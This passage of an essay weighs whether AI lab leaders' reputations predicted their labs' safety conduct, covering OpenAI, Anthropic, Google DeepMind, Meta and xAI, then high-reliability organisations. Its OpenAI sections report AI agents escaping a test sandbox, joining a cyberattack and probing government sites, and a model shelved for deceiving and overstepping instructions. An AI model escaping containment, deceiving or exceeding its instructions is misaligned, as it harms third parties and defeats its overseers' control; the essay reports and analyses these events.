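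Other colleagues defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI, but Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said Altman had been forthright about these conflicts of interest. Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

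The number of witnesses on each side is weak evidence here. People who fall out with a chief executive tend to leave, and those who stay have jobs and often shares to protect, so former colleagues will usually sound more critical than current ones. The critics also weren't independent of one another. Sutskever testified that he had collected examples of Altman's failings for more than a year, but he had acknowledged in an earlier deposition that much of his material came from Murati. Achiam's evidence is limited because a manager can be honest with one employee and deceive another.

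The verdict on 18 May 2026 did not settle any of this. Cai and Seetharaman report that after 11 days of testimony and arguments, the jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his case too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors decided when Musk had learned enough to sue. Gerrit De Vynck, a *Washington Post* reporter who covered the trial, told Bennett and Holmes of PBS that Musk said he had read only the first page of some of the documents OpenAI sent him. De Vynck was not sure how the jury would have ruled on the rest of the case.

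### What Musk wanted

Musk presented himself as the defender of a charity, but he had once wanted a for-profit OpenAI too. According to emails and an account that OpenAI published in 2024, he and the other founders agreed in 2017 that they needed a for-profit company, and he asked for a majority of the shares, control of the company and the role of chief executive. He wrote that he would have control at first but that this would "change quickly". When the others refused, he suggested merging OpenAI with Tesla.

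The emails OpenAI published weaken Musk's claim that making a profit was itself the betrayal, though OpenAI chose which ones to publish while in a dispute with him. Altman said at the trial that he had worried about Musk's attempts to gain more control, according to AP. The founders had started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

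Sutskever had applied this principle to both men in September 2017, when he wrote to them on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI. He told Altman, "We haven't been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process", and asked why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Brockman later became one of Altman's closest allies and resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman.

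The email is some of the best early evidence about Altman or Musk, because Sutskever wrote it privately and before anyone knew how things would turn out. It also shows why doubts about Altman were not a reason to prefer Musk. If Musk had won control in 2017, OpenAI might have had no board able to dismiss him, as its board later dismissed Altman for five days.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's record looks better in the summer and autumn of 2026, though the first pause followed a serious failure. In July the company discovered that thousands of its AI agents had broken out of a *sandbox*, a closed environment for testing unreleased models. Hundreds of them had joined a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face.

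OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI also admitted that it had not previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The company described the slowdown's limits fairly in *Pacing our model development*, writing that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

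A second problem tested a written promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks "during development", whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached that level. It announced that it would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

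Whether OpenAI fully kept this promise depends on how one reads it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the framework as a commitment to pause development. OpenAI says some Astra training continued under its strictest security rules and much of the rest stopped, which seems to fit the framework's requirement for safeguards during development. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Five weeks may have been enough to build the safeguards, but the dates alone don't show whether they were. The framework also allows OpenAI's leadership to reject its internal safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee, so Altman's judgment still matters.

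The new security measures soon failed. On 20 September another agent got round the restrictions on its test environment and reached the internet (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI published a technical report five days later and again stopped training its most advanced models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

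The pause seems to have hurt OpenAI's competitive position. In OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost". No law required them to stop, and President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

But OpenAI would have found it very hard to continue training. It had admitted to dozens of incidents, some involving government websites, and legislators were demanding a slowdown. Another attack could have brought lawsuits or a ban. Many reckless chief executives would also have stopped, so the pause is weaker evidence about Altman's character than the same decision would have been a year earlier.

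### The model OpenAI didn't release

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on *alignment* tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its instructions.

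OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra even though the model had caused no public disaster and the company could probably have released it without outsiders learning how badly it had scored. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thinks OpenAI deserves "a fair bit of credit" but objects to leaving such decisions to a private business.

The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so caution was also good business. OpenAI was also short of computing power and might have struggled to serve another popular model. Earlier that month, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

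The evidence about OpenAI's postponed share sale is weaker, because we have only Altman's word that safety work was the reason. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes the interview in which he said so, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that he did not blame the markets. The verdict in May had removed the main legal obstacle, so OpenAI may have given up an opportunity. But it would also have been an awkward time to ask the public for money, because new reports of its agents' hacking were still coming out.

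### Who would have predicted better?

A forecaster who trusted Altman would have answered yes to each question in this table, and one who distrusted him would have answered no. The first three questions could have been asked in 2019 and the rest in 2023.

| Question | What happened | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will the non-profit keep legal control? | Yes, after state officials got involved | Trust |
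| Will its board be able to remove Altman? | No, he returned after five days | Distrust |
| Will the cap on profits last? | No, OpenAI abolished it in 2025 | Distrust |
| Will the safety team get its computing power? | Apparently not | Distrust |
| Will departing staff be free to criticise OpenAI? | Not until Vox exposed the agreements | Distrust |
| Will OpenAI slow work on a model its own rules call too dangerous? | Yes, though some training continued | Trust |
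| Will it cancel a release because of bad safety tests? | Yes, GPT-6.1 Astra | Trust |
| Will it keep its test models under control? | No, agents escaped in July and September | Distrust |
| Will it put safety before a share sale? | It postponed the sale for uncertain reasons | Unclear |

Excluding the last question, the distrustful forecasts did better on five questions and the trusting ones on three. The *Brier score* also accounts for how confident the forecasters were. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better.

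| Probability of "yes" given to every question | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| 80% (strong trust) | 0.415 |
| 50% (no opinion) | 0.250 |
| 40% (mild distrust) | 0.235 |
| 20% (strong distrust) | 0.265 |

Strong trust scored much worse than having no opinion, strong distrust scored slightly worse, and mild distrust scored slightly better. These scores depend on which questions I included, and I chose them knowing the answers. More questions about releasing models would have favoured trust, and more about money would have favoured distrust.

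Distrust of Altman predicted OpenAI's conduct best on questions about accountability, such as whether a board could overrule him or former employees could speak freely. The early complaints about him were also mostly about accountability. The directors said he had not been candid with them, and Murati said he had undermined her. Few of his critics had direct evidence that he would release a model after it failed a safety test, and when a model did fail one, OpenAI withheld it. This fits Doris's idea of local traits, since someone might resist being overruled and still take a bad test result seriously.

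People who distrust a leader for different reasons can also make different predictions. A forecaster who thought Altman was hungry for power could have predicted that he would defeat the board, while one who thought he was a liar might have expected, quite wrongly, that his employees would be glad to see him go.

Someone who ignored Altman's character could have predicted several of OpenAI's decisions from the company's circumstances. A company that needs billions of dollars is likely to give investors better terms, and one in a race is likely to use scarce computing power for products. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to predict from competition alone, so it is some of the better evidence that the intentions of people inside OpenAI matter. We can't tell from it whether the intentions that mattered were mainly Altman's or those of Jain's safety staff.

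Much of the evidence against Altman was also secret when it would have been most useful. Sutskever's 2017 email became public in 2024 and Murati's 2022 memo in 2026. Outsiders who distrusted Altman in 2019 had little evidence besides rumour and their impressions of him, so some of their correct forecasts may have been lucky.

OpenAI's newest promise will be a harder test. In the November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, and to prove that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be,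 who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They did suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If OpenAI commits to a number and lets outsiders check it, a breach would be much easier to spot than a breach of the Charter's promise to help a rival. Judging by its record, OpenAI seems more likely to hold back a model that has plainly failed a test than to give someone else the power to stop it.

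## What do the records of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI show?

The records of the other four labs give some idea of whether a leader with a better reputation would have behaved differently in the same race, which we can't learn from OpenAI's record. Many people who work on AI safety trust Dario Amodei, and few of them trust Mark Zuckerberg. Elon Musk has been warning the public about AI for longer than either. For each lab we can ask what its leaders promised, what pressure they then faced, what the lab did, and how it explained any change.

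### Anthropic's first assurance

Amodei ran research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with a group of colleagues to start Anthropic. They had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership, wanted a company that put safety first, and thought the same technology would be safer under different people. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter Big Technology, Amodei said that the leaders of an AI company have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives.

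Dario Amodei had worked on AI's risks since 2016, but at OpenAI he also led the team that built GPT-3. According to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), he wanted to make that model as large as OpenAI's new supercomputer allowed, while some colleagues preferred to increase model size gradually. A forecaster in 2021 might have guessed that he would both worry about safety and build quickly, which is roughly what happened.

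Some early supporters expected more restraint. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic, believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in October 2022 and came away thinking that Anthropic would build powerful models for research but let its rivals release theirs first. Some employees later said that this had been the strategy at the time but never a commitment, and nobody seems to have put it in writing.

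Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for research, and did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, in November 2022, and won a huge audience. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat rival models on most of the usual tests. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of broken promises compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts a pledge not to advance the state of the art with Anthropic's claim that its next model "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

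ControlAI treats the pledge as a fact, although the evidence for it is a few people's memories. But it seems unlikely that Moskovitz and Branwen both misheard. Amodei probably said something reassuring enough to mislead an investor, whether or not he meant to, and Anthropic changed course without announcing it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had some severance agreements that barred former staff from criticising the company, and some also barred them from revealing that restriction. After a public complaint in July 2024, the co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic's case was milder because there is no sign that it threatened to take back shares people had already earned, as OpenAI did.

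### The promise to pause

Anthropic wrote its most important promise into its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, safety frameworks like this one became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

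In May 2025, the policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections of level 3, because its testers could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. But Anthropic had also been loosening the policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the day of the release, pointed out that the company had removed a 2023 promise to define level 4 before training any level 3 model. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the range of insiders that its level 3 security had to withstand.

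Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the company's promise to pause. *TIME* described the new condition for a delay.

| Subject | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release, except in an extreme emergency | Delay if Anthropic is leading the race and its leaders think the risk of catastrophe is significant |
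| Measures that the whole industry needs | Anthropic takes them alone | Anthropic recommends them to everyone |
| Future safety work | Requirements for each level | Public goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Amodei and Demis Hassabis had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

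Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

This defence is incomplete because Anthropic kept widening the exception it had warned about. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe. In 2024 it extended the exception to cases where any other developer was passing a dangerous threshold without similar safeguards. By 2026 it treated ordinary competition as sufficient reason to loosen its rules.

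Critics replied that Anthropic had known about competition when it made the promise, and that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would put it at a disadvantage. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *TIME* he was worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports Kaplan's argument, because in it one careful team achieves little if its rival doesn't believe its commitment. But the model also gives Anthropic a reason to make its commitments more believable instead of dropping them.

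Anthropic announced and explained the revision, so "broken promise" is too strong. But anyone who had joined or invested in the company because of the 2023 wording had misjudged what it would do under pressure. The wording is still changing. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth since 2023 and the fifth in 2026.

### Refusing the Pentagon

On the day the weaker policy took effect, Amodei met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wanted Anthropic to give up two other commitments. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from a court's later opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful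 uses by 27 February. Anthropic refused the day before.

On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Defence contractors also had to stop using Claude for Pentagon work. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

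Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude doing work the department considered authorised. The Washington judges decided what the government may exclude from its systems, not whether Anthropic was right to refuse.

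This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep a commitment. The demand came with a deadline and an obvious threat, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired. But $200 million is only a ten-thousandth of the $2 trillion valuation at which Anthropic was later preparing to sell shares, so the government's hostility probably did more damage than the loss of the money. Anthropic also gained from the publicity, and its app went to the top of Apple's download chart that weekend.

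Amodei held firm against the Pentagon that week but went back on the scaling policy's promise to pause, so a general judgment about whether he keeps his word would not have predicted both decisions. Differences between the two commitments may explain this. Accepting the Pentagon's demand would have meant crossing a specific line at a known moment, in full view of Anthropic's staff. The promise to pause depended on Anthropic's own judgment of its safeguards, and the company could rewrite the promise before anyone could point to a breach. Amodei may also have what John Doris calls local traits, being firm about what customers do with Claude but flexible about how fast Anthropic builds it.

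### Twice as fast

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, but most of a METR team working inside Anthropic thought the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. The team had been there since 12 August, with access to Anthropic's internal data and researchers. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

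Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers behind this judgment. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

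The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also leaves out some uncertainty, because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread to which the blogger added this argument after METR's report, suspects a different cause. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length. Anthropic's doubled a year later, so it may simply have got the same benefit late. Either way, the company's models were improving faster while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down.

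Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, who is now responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders could have learned from such a check whether Anthropic was maintaining the computing power it devoted to safety. They could not find this out for the 20% that OpenAI had promised.

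METR also found a problem with Anthropic's earlier disclosures. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said that the speed-up might plausibly have passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

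The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic had set a doubling attributable to AI as the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its scaling policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

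A forecaster applying McManus's theory of false accounts would watch for this kind of judgment, in which a company reads an ambiguous result as falling just short of its own threshold. METR had already complained in May that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey, which METR described as weak evidence about the overall risk (METR, 2026). In Anthropic's favour, the company gave the evaluators the data that showed the problem, and the evaluators published their criticism while the company was preparing to sell shares.

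None of this proves that Amodei broke a promise. In September he had named the acceleration as his first concern and written that pacing did not mean halting training. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting evaluators, and it admitted them. Critics can still fairly object that he asked the industry to slow down while letting his own company speed up for at least seven more weeks. Anthropic also released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, later that September.

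### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei went further and announced that Anthropic had put off *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (main passage quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

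Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz reported that Amodei called the wait experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit.

If Anthropic's models improve at 1.9 times the old rate, based on METR's estimate, and all progress stops for six weeks of the year, the average over the year would still be 1.9 × 46/52, or about 1.7 times the old rate. If the 14-day wait stretched the usual time from one model to the next from 91 days to 105, the rate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Both calculations exaggerate the slowdown, because researchers can do other useful work in the meantime.

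The delay is better evidence about Anthropic's intentions than OpenAI's pauses are about OpenAI's, because OpenAI paused after its own agents had escaped. But the delay is harder to verify. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would be odd for a company that was only pretending.

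Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but he thinks that making the risk very small would take years of slowdown, not weeks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes Amodei's claim that Anthropic's record validates its strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes doesn't.

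In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but in November it delayed training because they fell short. A forecaster who relied only on the policy's wording would have trusted the promise too much before February, and then been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic would delay training without it.

### Google DeepMind's lost safeguards

Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 for a reported £400 million. They asked Google to keep their technology out of military work and to set up an ethics board to oversee it. Google agreed, but it never said who was on the board, and outsiders have seen no sign that the board restrained anything.

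The founders then spent years trying to win legal independence, partly because they didn't think a single company should control very powerful AI. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Like WhatsApp's founders, they had sold their company and could no longer ensure that their promises were kept.

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, publicly promised that the company would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google dropped both limits in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, explained that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

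Hassabis may have changed his mind sincerely, since war had returned to Europe and AI had become central to American rivalry with China. But he was also defending a decision by his employer, so we can't tell how much he wanted it himself. In 2018 he signed a pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's new principles did not by themselves break it. Still, anyone who had relied on the conditions of the 2014 sale to predict Google's later policy would have been wrong.

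Google has a mixed record on publishing safety information. It released its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, ahead of the deadline that labs had agreed with governments. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a *model card*, a document describing a model's tests and limits. It published a short one about three weeks later and said the earlier release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its commitments.

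Hassabis already had a reputation for caution in January 2023, when *TIME* published an interview in which he warned against moving fast and breaking things. Within months, Google had merged its two AI labs under him to catch up with OpenAI. In September 2026 he endorsed the call to slow down, but Google DeepMind then sped up. It released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. Hassabis no longer ran daily operations, so his endorsement did not commit the people who did.

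### Meta's open models

Mark Zuckerberg made his best-known promise about AI in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He committed Meta to publishing the *weights* of its Llama models (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone could run and change them. He argued that openness would spread power more widely and make AI safer because more people could examine it. He was also frank that Meta had business reasons, since it didn't make its money by selling access to models and didn't want to depend on a rival's.

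Meta's business situation then changed as Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, Chinese companies gained ground with their own open models, and Meta began spending far more on AI. That July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta's lab under Alexandr Wang released its first major model, Muse Spark, without its weights, and said it hoped to open later versions.

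Zuckerberg had allowed for this change in spring 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing models if their abilities made doing so irresponsible. It is hard to say whether the change was good or bad for safety. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back or stop others from removing the safeguards, so many safety researchers were glad to see Meta become more cautious. But Zuckerberg's commercial reasons for openness predicted the change better than his principles did, since he became less committed to openness when it stopped serving Meta's business.

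In November 2024, Meta also relaxed the ban on military use in Llama's licence, making an exception for American agencies and their contractors. But it kept its promise to publish a safety framework before the international AI summit of February 2025.

Meta's worst known lapse, which was unrelated to openness, was a set of internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters revealed the guidelines in August 2025. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, but no public evidence shows that Zuckerberg had read them.

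### Musk's warnings and xAI's tests

Musk said in 2014 that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and compared building it to summoning a demon. He helped found OpenAI partly out of that fear. If stated concern predicted safety conduct, xAI would have been among the most careful labs.

xAI has been one of the least careful labs. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a fuller version within three months, but didn't publish it until August. In July its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. The company apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions. Within a day or so of the incident, it launched a more powerful model, Grok 4, without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised this, and xAI published a model card six weeks after the launch.

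A more harmful failure began at the end of December 2025, when users found that Grok would undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. X first restricted the feature to paying users and only later blocked such edits of real people. Companies that make image generators have known about this danger for years, and ordinary testing would have found the problem in Grok.

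xAI also gave up a legal commitment. Musk had set it up in 2023 as a benefit corporation, which has to consider the public good as well as profit. CNBC reported that it had dropped this status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for putting profit first.

Musk has kept some commitments. He published the weights of older Grok models as promised, though sometimes late. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers, including xAI, test their models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement, then decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

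One explanation is that Musk defines safety differently. He has said that the safest AI is one that seeks the truth, and he criticizes much of what other labs do as censorship. Former employees told *The Verge* in February 2026 that xAI had little safety work left and that Musk wanted a less restrained model. They may have exaggerated if they left on bad terms, but their account fits what Grok did.

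Musk's conduct at other companies would have been a better guide to xAI's conduct than his speeches about AI. In 2018 he paid $20 million to settle the SEC's charge that he misled investors about taking Tesla private, though a jury later cleared him in a shareholders' lawsuit over the same statement. In 2020 he reopened Tesla's California factory in defiance of local health rules. Yet SpaceX has carried astronauts since 2020 under NASA's close supervision. He seems able to run a careful operation when an important customer insists on it, but no customer has done so at xAI.

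### Would reputation have sorted the labs?

This table covers the four labs' main commitments. "Revised" means the lab changed a commitment before any clear breach, and "broken" means it failed to do what it had said it would do.

| Lab | Commitment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not to push the frontier (disputed) | Dropped by 2024 without an announcement |
| Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for a model that might help make bioweapons | Kept, after changes to the rules |
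| Anthropic | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Revised in 2026 |
| Anthropic | No autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Kept at a cost |
| Anthropic | Admit embedded evaluators | Kept, with heavy redactions |
| Google DeepMind | An ethics board after the 2014 sale | Apparently broken |
| Google | No AI for weapons | Revised in 2025 |
| Google | Publish safety information about new models | Broken for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then met late |
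| Meta | Publish its models openly | Revised in 2025 and 2026 |
| Meta | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Kept |
| xAI | Finish its safety framework by May 2025 | Broken, then met in August |
| xAI | Operate as a benefit corporation | Dropped by 2024 without an announcement |
| xAI | Publish older models | Kept, sometimes late |

Counting these results would be a poor way to rank the labs, because a lab that promises nothing has no promises to break or revise. Anthropic has made more detailed promises than the others, so it has had more to revise.

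In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published independent grades of companies' safety practices, given by a panel of experts. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. The grades are rough and depend partly on what companies disclose. The panel also knew the leaders' reputations, so the grades may make reputation look like a better predictor of safety conduct than it is.

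Ranking the leaders by how long and how loudly they had warned about AI would have predicted the panel's grades hardly better than guessing. Musk would have come first, followed by Amodei, Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg. Of the ten possible pairs of labs, this ranking would have placed the better-graded lab higher in five and lower in four. The two labs in the remaining pair received the same grade.

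Without Musk, the same ranking gets five of six pairs right, but with only four labs, a random order would do at least that well one time in six. Moving Musk to the bottom gives eight right and one wrong out of the original ten. Someone might have ranked him there after looking at his dealings with regulators, but that is easier to think of now than it would have been in 2023.

The leaders' reputations would probably have helped an observer predict that Anthropic would be more careful than Meta, but they would have been much less useful for predicting whether a lab would keep a promise under competition. Amodei had the best reputation of the five leaders, yet Anthropic rewrote its most demanding promise within two and a half years.

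Some of these records are also stronger evidence about the leader's character than others. Hassabis had to ask Google for independence and didn't get it, so the end of the weapons ban is weak evidence about his character. Musk controls his company and could have ordered a safety report for Grok 4 at any time.

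## Can an organisation be safe whoever leads it?

Musk's character alone can't explain why SpaceX has been more careful than xAI. Researchers have debated since the 1980s whether good organisation can keep dangerous work safe through many changes of leader.

### Ships that keep losing their captains

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that run dangerous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility that runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In 1990 Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but didn't, and classing it as high-reliability if the count is in the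 tens of thousands.

The carriers are the most relevant case because their leaders change so often. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described young crews landing jets about once a minute on a moving deck. The captain and most of the crew leave within a few years, so a ship constantly loses people who know how to run it. The researchers found that this turnover also helped, because crews never stopped training and people who moved between ships took good ideas with them. Each new captain also takes over routines that the Navy requires of every carrier, and he has little power to abolish them.

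Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), reduced the findings about such organisations to five principles:

1. *Preoccupation with failure.* People treat small errors as warnings. A seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day it honoured him at a ceremony.
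2. *Reluctance to simplify.* People resist settling on one convenient explanation. Paul Schulman, who studied Diablo Canyon, found that its departments kept different views of how the plant might fail, and argued them out before changing anything.
3. *Sensitivity to operations.* People in charge follow the work as it happens. Naval officers talk of "having the bubble" when they hold the whole situation in their heads, and an officer who loses it should say so at once.
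4. *Commitment to resilience.* People prepare for the errors they fail to prevent. A pilot landing on a carrier goes to full power on touching the deck, in case the plane's hook misses the wire that should stop it.
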